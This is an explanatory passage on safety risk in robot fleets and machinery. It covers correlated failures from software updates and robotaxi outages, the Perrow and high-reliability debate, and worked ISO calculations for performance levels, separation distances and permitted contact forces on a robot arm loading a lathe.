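Boeing took years to deliver a few hundred aircraft with the same error, but a software update can spread an error to that many machines in minutes. In a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 robots, four fail each year for unrelated reasons. The maker also sends every robot the same updates, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that a bad one makes all 10,000 fail. On average, bad updates then cause 10 failures a year (10,000 × 1/1,000), more than twice as many as the unrelated faults.

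The operator would probably never know that the true long-run average is 14 failures a year. There is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without a bad update (0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99), and the records would then show about 40 failures, or four a year. Even a long, accurate accident record is therefore weak evidence about this kind of risk.

Makers can reduce the average number of failures by sending updates out in stages. If they first send each update to 100 robots, and catch nine out of ten bad updates in this trial, the average falls from 10 failures a year to about 1.1. Most of the remaining failures come from bad updates that look harmless in the trial, for example because the fault appears only in winter.

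On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world without releasing it in stages. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. After analysing the failure, CrowdStrike recommended releasing this type of update in stages.

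The same channel lets a maker correct a shared error quickly. In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because both mispredicted how it would move behind the tow truck pulling it. Two human drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake minutes apart. Waymo updated its cars within about a month and filed a recall covering 444 of them. But an update can reach every car without fixing the fault. That winter, Tesla's recall of about two million cars strengthened the checks on whether drivers using Autopilot were paying attention. After further crashes, the US road safety agency opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update had worked.

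When a robot's modules are updated separately, a new version of one module can break an assumption in another. In *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), Qin, Luan and colleagues propose measuring how many chains of tasks still work after an upgrade and how often the operator has to return to the old version. They note that existing benchmarks mostly measure whether a robot completes its task and rarely test upgrades. They do not estimate how often upgrades cause failures in working fleets.

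### Robotaxis that stopped together

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a surge in confirmation requests created a backlog.

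Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble for the first five hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above the usual volume, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff retrieved the remaining cars, roughly 60. The count of stops overstates the effect of the dark signals because it includes long stops in ordinary congestion.

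Video at a city hearing showed fire trucks and buses stuck behind stationary Waymos (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved one of its cars themselves.

The confirmation check makes sense for a single car, but a small remote team can serve a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. The power cut made hundreds of cars request help at once. Some of the stalled cars also blocked each other. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, argues that such a jam is hard to clear if the operator treats each car as independent, because one car may have to move before another can.

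Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests to its remote workers and a way to mark a blackout area so that its cars send fewer requests. This reduces the workers' load but leaves more decisions to the cars in conditions where the company previously thought a human check was worthwhile. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and phone networks as well as the power supply.

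A stoppage in the Chinese city of Wuhan had no such outside trigger. Robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service began stopping in the road at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). There were minor collisions, but police reported no injuries. A traffic officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) said at least 100 cars had stopped.

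*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the fast traffic, and a 20-minute journey took almost two hours. Stopping is usually safe for a factory robot, but a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new hazard. A fleet that responds to every serious fault by stopping can create that hazard in a hundred places at once.

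The cause remains uncertain. Zhu Xichan of Tongji University told Wang that the link between the cars and Baidu's central system had probably failed. Another industry expert, cited in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), thought a safety self-check had stopped the cars by design. Both could be true if the cars are programmed to stop when they lose the link.

China's regulators stopped issuing new driverless car licences nationwide after an outage at Baidu (The Straits Times, *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*). They resumed after an industry-wide review that ended in late June (The Straits Times, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze*, 2026). Passengers in outlying parts of Wuhan could order cars again by August, but in early September Baidu had still not published the cause of the outage or the remedy, so its competitors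 could not check whether their own fleets had the same weakness.

### Intrusions that spread from robot to robot

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including four-legged and humanoid models. An attacker within wireless range could take full control of a robot, which could then take over others nearby automatically. Unitree said soon afterwards that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to users. The researchers did not report that anyone had used the flaw to seize a fleet.

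How far such an intrusion would spread depends on how many vulnerable robots each compromised one can reach. If the average is 0.5, an outbreak from one robot compromises about two in total and dies out. If the average is 2, the number of newly compromised robots doubles at each step until few vulnerable ones remain within reach. Scattered household robots may stay below the threshold of one, while robots that share a warehouse could easily exceed it. Keeping robots on separate networks and installing fixes promptly lower the average.

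Accidental faults can spread through some of the same connections. Feng and colleagues argue that failures in robots seldom stay in the layer where they begin, and that manufacturers have tended to focus on accuracy and cost and treat security as an afterthought. The AI agents involved in the incidents of 2026 could also affect one another through the messages and files they exchanged.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

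The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the control-room light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much cooling water and reduced the emergency supply.

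Perrow identified two properties that make a system prone to large-scale accidents. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot observe. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so quickly that nobody has time to step in. He expected small failures to occasionally combine into a disaster in systems with both properties, and he expected extra safety devices to add new interactions. He thought better management could not fully solve the problem, because operators need freedom to deal with surprises, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures. He recommended abandoning nuclear power but thought that air travel could be made safer.

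Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, responded by studying US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which seemed to defy this prediction. They called these "high-reliability organisations". On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can halt a landing, and decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Crews train constantly, and people who report their own mistakes can earn praise for it. The research implies that a complex, tightly coupled system can run for decades with very few serious accidents, and that the danger grows when these habits weaken.

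Aviation's safety record mostly supports the Berkeley researchers. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying in an airline accident or attack fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. The risk fell roughly 40-fold even as aircraft became more complex and more automated. The MAX crashes also fit the idea of decaying habits, since Boeing had evidence of slow pilot reactions and did not act on it. But a follower of Perrow could reply that MCAS was itself a safety device, and that it introduced a deadly interaction.

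Nuclear power's record is harder for the optimists to explain. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged the cores of five reactors in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. The usual international target for existing plants is no more than one per 10,000. Three of the five reactors were at Fukushima, where a single tsunami in 2011 flooded generators and switchgear meant to back each other up. Japan's parliamentary commission nevertheless called that accident man-made, because the operator and regulators had known of the tsunami risk and failed to act. If the commission was right, better organisation could have prevented the accident.

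Both theories are hard to refute. Perrow gave no accident rate, so a long safe period does not contradict him, and after any disaster his critics can say that the organisation was not highly reliable. The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to compare the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by examining near misses with US nuclear weapons. He had expected the evidence to support Perrow's critics, but found more support for Perrow, including cases in which a backup itself created a danger.

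Leveson and three colleagues criticised both sides in 2009 for treating reliability and safety as nearly the same thing. MCAS illustrates their objection. On both fatal flights, it responded to a false sensor reading as Boeing had designed it to, so making MCAS itself more reliable would not have prevented the crashes.

Perrow's idea of coupling is still useful to the maker of a robot fleet, who can partly choose how tightly its robots are coupled. Updating every robot within an hour may spread a new error before anyone notices it. Spreading the update over three weeks gives the maker time to stop, but the last robots keep any fault the update was meant to repair until the end.

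## How do engineers assess and reduce the risk of a robot?

Engineers normally assess robots one installation at a time, usually following ISO 12100, an international standard on designing safe machines. The standard covers harm to people but not damage to property or the environment. The current edition dates from 2010. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) circulated a draft of a new edition that keeps the basic steps and adds passages on cyberattacks and machine learning. ISO's members rejected that draft, and a ballot on the next one opened in July 2026, according to Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026).

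The designer sets the machine's limits, identifies its hazards, estimates the risk of each, decides whether that risk is acceptable and reduces it if it is not. A safeguard can create a new hazard, so the designer then assesses the changed machine in the same way.

Suppose a small metalworking shop wants a robot arm to load a lathe. The arm takes steel blanks from a tray, puts them in the lathe and lays the finished parts on a second tray. A worker refills the first tray, empties the second and measures parts at a bench nearby. The owner would prefer not to fence off the arm, because the worker goes in and out of the area around it all day.

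### Limits and tasks

The limits describe who will use the installation, for what, where and for how long. Here the intended use is loading blanks of up to 5 kg. The integrator must also allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a worker reaching past the arm to save a few seconds. ISO's draft excludes illegal misuse and behaviour that nobody could readily predict, but designers must still consider cyberattacks that could affect safety. The people at risk include technicians, apprentices and visitors who know nothing about robots. The space limits cover the arm's full reach and the room a technician needs behind the lathe. The time limits cover how long parts such as brakes last before they wear out.

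The integrator then looks for hazards in every task. The draft lists 15 tasks as a minimum, and several of them interrupt normal production: clearing jams, restarting, fault-finding, cleaning and repair. An assessment that covered only normal production would miss most of the situations in which robots are known to have killed people.

| Task | What could go wrong | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refilling the tray | The arm returns for a blank while the worker is reaching in | Blow to the chest, or crushing against the lathe |
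| Teaching the arm a new path | The arm moves to a wrong point with the programmer beside it | Crushing |
| Clearing a jammed blank | The arm resumes its cycle when the blank comes free | Crushed hand or chest |
| Cleaning the gripper | Someone else restarts the robot | Crushed fingers |
| Replacing a brake | The arm drops under its own weight | Head injury |
| Measuring parts nearby | The gripper loses a blank at full speed | Injury from flying metal |

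Teams can search for such hazards from the top down or from the bottom up. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), a reprint of ISO's practical guide to these methods, describes a top-down search as starting from a checklist of injuries and working back to their causes. An inexperienced team may assume that the checklist is complete. A bottom-up search starts from the hazards and considers everything that could go wrong with each, which can be more thorough but can also take far too long. The guide describes identifying hazards as the most important step, because a team cannot reduce risks it has not found.

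### Estimating the risk

For each row of the table, the team estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. The likelihood depends on how often and how long people are exposed, how probable the dangerous event is, and whether they could get out of the way.

One common tool is a matrix that rates risk by the severity and likelihood of an injury. In the guide's example, a "serious" injury, from which the victim can eventually return to work, is a high risk if it is "likely" and a medium risk if it is "unlikely". Another tool adds a severity score to a probability score. A severity of 95 and a probability of 80 make 175, and a total of 160 or more is a high risk. If a second team assesses the same robot and scores the probability at 60, the total is 155 and the risk is medium.

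The guide itself says that such scores are highly subjective, that numbers can make them look objective, and that different teams will not always agree. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made a more fundamental criticism in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed mathematically that a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

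According to the guide, the benefit comes from working through the hazards systematically, however precise the result. ISO likewise advises designers to focus on reducing risks rather than measuring them exactly. This defence is reasonable when one team compares the same robot before and after a change, since the team's biases affect both scores, but it is weak when a buyer compares robots from two makers or a company uses a "medium" rating to argue that it need do no more.

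An accident record cannot settle the matter either. The draft warns designers not to infer a low risk from few accidents or none.

### When is the risk low enough?

The team next decides whether each risk needs further reduction. The draft introduces the term "tolerable risk" for a level of risk that people accept in a given context under society's current values and that must at least meet the legal requirements. The French labour ministry objected to how the draft's flowchart uses this idea. According to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, the ministry thinks a designer could declare a risk tolerable and skip the reduction steps that the EU's Machinery Regulation requires. The third draft keeps the flowchart unchanged.

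In the lathe example, suppose the shop could halve the arm's speed without slowing production, because the lathe is the slower machine. A designer who has to reduce risks as far as practicable would lower the speed, while one who stops once the risk is tolerable might leave it unchanged.

### Safer design, then safeguards, then instructions

Designers must reduce risks in a fixed order. They start with the design of the machine itself, because this is the only stage at which they can remove a hazard altogether. In the lathe shop, the best solution would be a drawer that the worker fills from outside the arm's reach. If there is no room for one, a larger tray can cut refills from six an hour to one. The integrator can also slow the arm, round the edges of the gripper and limit its grip force. The gap between the arm and the lathe should be either wide enough for a person to stand in safely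 or too narrow to enter. At the Michigan die-casting plant, the steel pole left a gap that a person could enter but not stand in safely.

The next step is to add guards, which are physical barriers, and protective devices such as light curtains and laser scanners. Here a scanner near the floor detects the worker's legs and stops the arm. The scanner can't stop flying metal, so the lathe keeps its solid door, and an interlock prevents the lathe from turning while the door is open. The integrator also fits an emergency stop, but only to supplement these protections, because someone has to notice the danger and press it.

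Safeguards work only if people leave them in place. ISO's draft lists common motives for bypassing them: they slow production, are awkward to use, prevent a task or seem pointless to the worker. If the scanner stops the arm whenever someone walks to the measuring bench, somebody will probably find a way to disable the scanner. Since 2023, the standard for safety controls has required designers to minimise these motives, according to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by DGUV, the German accident insurers' association. The integrator could move the bench, or program the arm to slow down when someone passes and stop only when they come closer.

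Instructions, warning signs, training and protective equipment come last, for the risks that remain. Designers must not use them in place of a feasible technical measure, because even experienced workers forget instructions and take shortcuts.

### How reliably must the robot stop?

Once the arm's safety depends on a scanner, the integrator has to decide how reliable the stop must be. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety controls, includes a method for choosing this reliability, which it calls the required performance level. The German accident insurers' research institute (IFA, 2017) explains the three judgements the integrator makes. The first is how severe an injury could be, which is "slight" if it normally heals and "serious" if it is permanent or fatal. The second is exposure, which is "frequent" if people enter the danger area more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than a twentieth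 of the machine's operating time there. The third is whether a person could realistically avoid the harm.

| Injury | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom and brief | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Seldom and brief | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

The arm could crush someone against the lathe, so the injury is serious. Under the 2023 edition, avoidance is "scarcely possible" if the danger develops too fast, there is no room to escape, or the person can't perceive it. The worker at the tray can't step back because the lathe is behind him. With the small tray he would enter every ten minutes, and the stop would need PL e. With the larger tray he enters once an hour for two minutes, a thirtieth of the time, so the stop needs only PL d, which is easier to build.

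This result agrees with the robot standard, ISO 10218. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition sets PL d as the default for a protective stop, and a designer who wants a different level must justify it with a more detailed risk assessment.

The method has abrupt boundaries. A machine that a worker enters every 14 minutes needs a stop one grade better than a machine entered every 16 minutes. The highest severity class is "serious", so a machine that could kill one person gets the same grade as one that could kill 50, if exposure and the chance of avoiding harm are the same. This makes sense for a lathe, but it gives a designer no reason to demand more of a control system whose failure could cause a large-scale accident.

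Designers can also lower the required level by one grade if they judge the dangerous event improbable. The 2023 edition requires them to document their reasons but no longer explains how to estimate the probability. IFA warns that a good accident record on similar machines does not show that their safeguards are better than necessary, because the safeguards may be the reason for the good record.

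### Adding up the failure rates

Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives the range of dangerous failures per hour for each performance level. A dangerous failure is one that would stop the safety function from working if someone needed it. It causes an injury only if a person then enters the robot's area and the arm hits them. Some engineers instead use safety integrity levels (SIL), a scale from the IEC standards for electronic safety systems, and the two scales largely correspond.

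| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them in continuous use | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

The arm stops only if the scanner detects the worker, the controller processes the signal and the drive cuts the motion. A failure in any of them defeats the stop, so the integrator adds their rates:

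- scanner: 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour
- controller: 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour
- drive stop: 0.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour
- total: 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The total dangerous failure rate is within the range for PL d. It equals one dangerous failure in about 760 years for a single robot running continuously, or 1.3 a year across 1,000 such robots. The scanner accounts for two-thirds of the total, and its rate alone is too high for PL e, so a better controller or drive could not bring the system up to PL e.

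The sum also depends on how the designer defines the safety function. IFA describes a large machine with 50 drives that all stop when someone presses an emergency button. At the rate given above for each drive, the drives alone would add up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only PL c. IFA recommends counting only the drives that could hurt a person at a given spot. This is reasonable, since a distant drive that keeps turning does not endanger that person, but it relies on the designer correctly identifying where people stand.

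### What else PL d requires

To reach PL d, the parts need a suitable structure as well as a low failure rate. The standard sorts structures into categories. Categories B and 1 are the simplest, and a single fault can disable the stop in either. Category 2 adds automatic tests. A category 3 system still works after any single fault, usually because it has two channels, and a category 4 system also keeps working when undetected faults build up. Designers can reach PL d with category 2 or 3. The previous edition of the robot standard required category 3 for nearly every safety function, but the new edition has largely dropped this rule.

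Category 2 is cheaper, but its tests must run at least 100 times as often as people trigger the stop, or run at the moment of each trigger and still prevent the harm. If the worker enters once an hour, the tests must run at least every 36 seconds. Designers must also estimate what share of dangerous failures the tests detect. Keyence's *PL Parameters* classifies a share below 60% as no detection and only 99% or more as high.

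From category 2 upwards, the designer must also guard against common-cause failures. A checklist awards points for measures such as separating the cables of the two channels, and the system needs at least 65 out of 100. A system could therefore pass without the measure needed to prevent a particular common-cause failure.

Other requirements concern mistakes that people make during design, which failure rates don't measure. Designers need a written plan for avoiding these mistakes, and the rules for developing safety software become stricter at higher performance levels. Someone must then analyse the finished system and test that the stop works. A weak part limits the level of the whole stop function, so if the controller's software meets only the requirements for PL c, the stop cannot be PL d, however small the sum of the failure rates. The standard has no specific requirements for software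 that uses artificial intelligence, such as a robot's learned controller.

The reliability of the calculated rate depends on its inputs. The preferred source is the maker's data sheet, followed by databases and tables of typical values. For some types of component, if the maker has no data, the 2023 edition lets a designer assume that each channel of the controller runs for an average of ten years before a dangerous failure, but then limits the result to PL c. The ten-year figure is invented, but unlike the unjustified probability in the Therac-25's safety analysis, it is deliberately cautious and comes with that limit.

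### How far away must the scanner detect someone?

A reliable stop is useless if the worker reaches the arm before it stops. The standard ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between the danger and the point at which the scanner must detect a person. Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855* gives the formula in the 2024 edition:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S is the separation distance, K is the speed at which the person approaches, and T is the total time from detection to standstill. DDS allows for how far someone can reach before or beyond the point of detection, and Z covers other allowances, such as the scanner's measuring error. The 2010 edition combined DDS and Z in a single term, C.

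Suppose the scanner takes 0.1 seconds to react and the controller and arm take another 0.4, so T is 0.5 seconds. The 2010 edition assumed a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, which gives 0.8 metres. With 1.1 metres for an outstretched arm and 0.1 for measuring error, the total is:

S = (1.6 × 0.5) + 1.1 + 0.1 = 2.0 metres

The 2024 edition also requires designers to include the distance a hazard moves towards the person after detection, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*. If the gripper travels another 0.3 metres towards the worker while braking, the scanner must detect the worker when they are 2.3 metres from the gripper.

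Under this formula, a designer can shorten the required distance by 16 centimetres for every tenth of a second cut from the arm's stopping time. Worn brakes lengthen it by the same amount for every tenth of a second they add. The calculation does not allow for a person running towards the arm at 3 metres per second, who would need another 0.7 metres.

In a small workshop, the space between the lathe and the bench may be less than 2.3 metres. The arm would then stand still for much of the day, and the worker would have a strong reason to disable the scanner. The owner could install a fence instead, or use an arm that can touch people without injuring them.

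### How fast may the arm touch someone?

Robots that work without fences usually limit their force. ISO first published limits for different parts of the body in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, and the 2025 robot standard incorporates that document. The 2016 limit for a brief collision with the chest is 280 newtons, roughly the weight of a 28 kg object.

To convert this into a speed, engineers treat the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The chest is the spring. At the moment of greatest compression, it has absorbed all the energy of the relative motion:

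½μv² = F² / 2k, and therefore v = F / √(μk)

F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the chest and μ is the "reduced mass", which combines the masses of the person and the robot. The specification uses 40 kg for the upper body and 25 newtons per millimetre for the chest. The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus its load, so an arm with 30 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg blank counts as 20 kg. Then:

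- μ = 1 / (1/40 + 1/20) = 13.3 kg
- v = 280 / √(13.3 × 25,000) ≈ 0.485 metres per second

The arm may therefore move at just under half a metre per second wherever it could hit the worker's chest. A heavier arm must move more slowly, but the permitted speed never falls below 0.28 metres per second, because μ cannot exceed the person's 40 kg. This is slightly above the 0.25 metres per second that the robot standard sets as the maximum for its "reduced speed" function.

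The formula applies only if the worker can move away after the blow. If the arm clamps him against the lathe, the 2016 limit for the chest falls to 140 newtons, and even a slow arm can exceed this by continuing to push, as the robot in Michigan did. Pressure also matters, because a force of 280 newtons on a pad of 10 square centimetres produces 28 newtons per square centimetre, but the same force on the corner of a steel blank could produce ten times as much. The specification gives no permitted force for a brief blow to the head, so the integrator has to keep the arm away from a worker who bends over the tray.

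The limits are approximate. Researchers in Mainz derived the pressure limits by pressing a probe against 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. Pain starts well before injury, so the limits leave a safety margin, but that margin may be smaller for children and frail people. Integrators therefore usually measure the force and pressure on the finished installation rather than relying on the formula alone.

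### Four ways to search for failures

All these calculations depend on the team having found the important hazards. Engineers have several more systematic methods for finding them, and each would reveal something different about the lathe shop.

In **failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA)**, the team asks how each part could fail, what would happen and whether anyone would notice. For example, if a relay's contacts weld together, the drive keeps its power after the controller has signalled a stop. The remedy is a second relay and a test that detects the welded one. FMEA is good at identifying failures of single parts, and DGUV reports that the 2023 edition generally requires it as the basis for estimating how many failures the automatic tests will detect.

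Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) tends to miss combinations of failures, and accidents in which nothing breaks. Its traditional scoring is also questionable. Many teams rate severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings, so a potentially fatal failure rated 9 × 2 × 5 gets the same 90 points as a minor one rated 3 × 6 × 5. In their joint 2019 handbook, car makers' associations in the United States and Germany replaced this multiplication with a table that gives priority to severity.

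**Fault tree analysis** works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised it in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. For the arm to hit the worker at full speed, the worker must enter the robot's work area and the stop must fail. The stop fails if the scanner, the controller or the drive fails, or if someone has bypassed the scanner.

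The tree lets an engineer compare these causes. The three parts have a combined dangerous failure rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If nobody discovered such a failure until a yearly inspection, the stop would be out of action for about 0.07% of the time on average (1.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 ÷ 2), so about one entry in 1,500 would be unprotected. If workers bypassed the scanner on one shift in 100, one entry in 100 would be unprotected, or 15 times as many. In that case, buying PL e equipment would hardly change the total number of unprotected entries.

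The bypass rate of one shift in 100 is an assumption, and the true rate may be higher. In a 2006 survey by the German accident insurers, respondents estimated that people had bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on machines, at least temporarily. That estimate is old and based on opinion, but even a much lower rate of bypassing would add more risk than equipment failure does. A fault tree includes bypassing only if the analyst thinks of it, and if the tree covers only electronic parts, its result will be precise but omit the main cause.

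In a **hazard and operability study (HAZOP)**, which the British chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s, a team looks for departures from the intended process by applying guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse", "early" and "other than" to each step. For the step "the arm puts a blank in the lathe", the team might use "early" to consider the arm arriving before the door has opened, and "other than" to consider the gripper closing on a sleeve. The team can find situations this way that it would miss by working through a list of parts. The study takes a lot of time, and its results depend on who takes part. The team also assumes that the intended process is safe.

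**System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** addresses accidents in which every part works as designed. Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, developed it from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control. The team draws a diagram showing who or what controls the robot, including the workers and their supervisor, and what information each receives. For every command, the team then asks whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

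In the lathe shop, one such command is the reset that restarts the arm. Suppose a technician is behind the lathe, where the scanner cannot detect him, and the operator presses reset because the area looks empty. No part has failed, so an FMEA could easily overlook the accident. The integrator might put the reset button where the operator can see behind the lathe, or have the technician lock the robot off and keep the key.

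STPA gives no probabilities, so the integrator cannot use it to decide whether a stop needs PL c or PL d. STPA can also produce very long lists of unsafe commands, and an analyst who leaves the technician out of the diagram will miss this accident too.

In a 2019 paper, Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on the same collision-avoidance system for cars. Both methods found hazards of every main type, but FMEA found more failures of individual components, while STPA found more software errors and slightly more problems in how components interacted. This was a single case study, and the results may partly reflect the analysts' skill. But the differences fit what each method has analysts look for, and they suggest that FMEA alone is a weaker choice for a robot whose behaviour depends mostly on software.

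## Which standards and laws apply to robots?

ISO 12100, ISO 13849-1 and ISO 10218 are voluntary standards, written by committees and sold by standards bodies, and no law requires the integrator of the lathe cell to follow them. Laws set the basic duties, usually in broad terms, and don't specify how fast an arm may move or how often its stop may fail. Engineers take those limits from standards, and regulators, buyers, insurers and courts often use the same limits to judge the engineers' work.

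### How a committee writes a standard

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. They nominate experts to a working group, which writes a draft and tries to reach consensus on it. The members then vote, and the draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 24 participating members vote, seven can block a draft that the other 17 support. If a draft fails, the committee revises it and tries again, as it is now doing with ISO 12100. At least every five years, the members decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw each published standard.

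The working group for ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, has 160 members. Nelson Shea, who leads the group and works for the robot arm maker Universal Robots, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that most members come from industry, including robot makers, integrators, suppliers and companies that use robots. Others come from test laboratories and universities. The latest revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

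European countries adopt finished standards quickly. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) approved Part 1 of ISO 10218 in January 2025, a month before ISO published it, because the two organisations develop many standards in parallel. CEN's members must then make the text a national standard without altering it (*EN ISO 10218-1*, 2025).

### How a voluntary text gains force

In the EU, the Commission can cite a European standard in the Official Journal after consultants have checked it against the law. The standard is then harmonised, and a maker that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that an authority that thinks the machine breaks the law has to show why. A maker may use another method but must show that it meets the legal requirements. IBF Solutions warns in *Current developments regarding ISO and IEC standards in the EU Official Journal* that people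 often overestimate the presumption. Machinery law also requires designers to consider the state of the art, which can move ahead of a cited standard.

Contracts can make a standard binding anywhere. If a car maker writes ISO 10218 into a purchase order, an integrator who ignores it breaches the contract. An insurer can also make cover or the premium depend on compliance.

Courts use standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done. In the United States, compliance helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry did not supply them either. In the EU, a new product liability directive will cover products sold from 9 December 2026. It requires courts to presume that a product was defective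 if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred.

### What ISO 10218 requires

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot itself and is mainly for its maker. Part 2 covers the robot "application", which includes the gripper or other tool, the workpiece, the program and the intended use. The integrator must safeguard the application and give the customer a manual for the whole installation that states its limits of movement and the recommended training. Nelson Shea points out that many factories assemble purchased parts themselves and wrongly assume that Part 2 does not concern them. If the owner of the metalworking shop bolted the arm to the floor and programmed it, he would have the integrator's duties.

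The 2011 edition treated industrial robots of all sizes alike, but the 2025 edition divides them into two classes. Class I is for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, and Part 1 includes a test of the maximum force they can exert. IBF Solutions reports that Class I safety functions usually need only PL b, and that most industrial robots will be in Class II, which has stricter requirements. The maximum permitted rate of dangerous failures is ten times higher for PL b than for PL d. The higher limit is reasonable for an arm that can barely push a person, but a weak arm can still cut someone if the integrator fits a blade, so the tool needs its own assessment under Part 2.

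The new edition also replaces a blanket reliability level with an explicit list of safety functions. Part 1 now requires more than 20 functions, up from just a few, and an annex to Part 2 gives a default level for almost every function an integrator might need:

| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous functions when someone presses the button | PL c |
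| Protective stop | Stops the hazard when a scanner or other device detects a person | PL d |
| Enabling function | Stops the robot unless the programmer holds a switch in the right position | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 millimetres per second | PL d |

The emergency stop has a lower level because it only supplements the other safeguards. The standard also adds a "normal stop" for uses such as the end of a shift, partly to discourage workers from using the emergency stop as an off switch. The normal stop must not release the load unintentionally.

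An explicit list of functions helps an integrator who has built few robot cells and might otherwise forget one. But as with a hazard checklist, a team may not consider anything that isn't on the list.

Both parts now include cybersecurity, but only where it affects safety. For example, an integrator has to consider an intruder who raises the arm's speed limit, but not one who steals production data.

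### Why no robot is collaborative by itself

Manufacturers sell "cobots", light arms with rounded surfaces and sensitive force control, as robots that can work beside people. But an arm that could bump a worker harmlessly with a padded gripper could stab them if fitted with a screwdriver. The manufacturer cannot know which tool the customer will fit, so ISO 10218 classifies applications, rather than arms, as collaborative.

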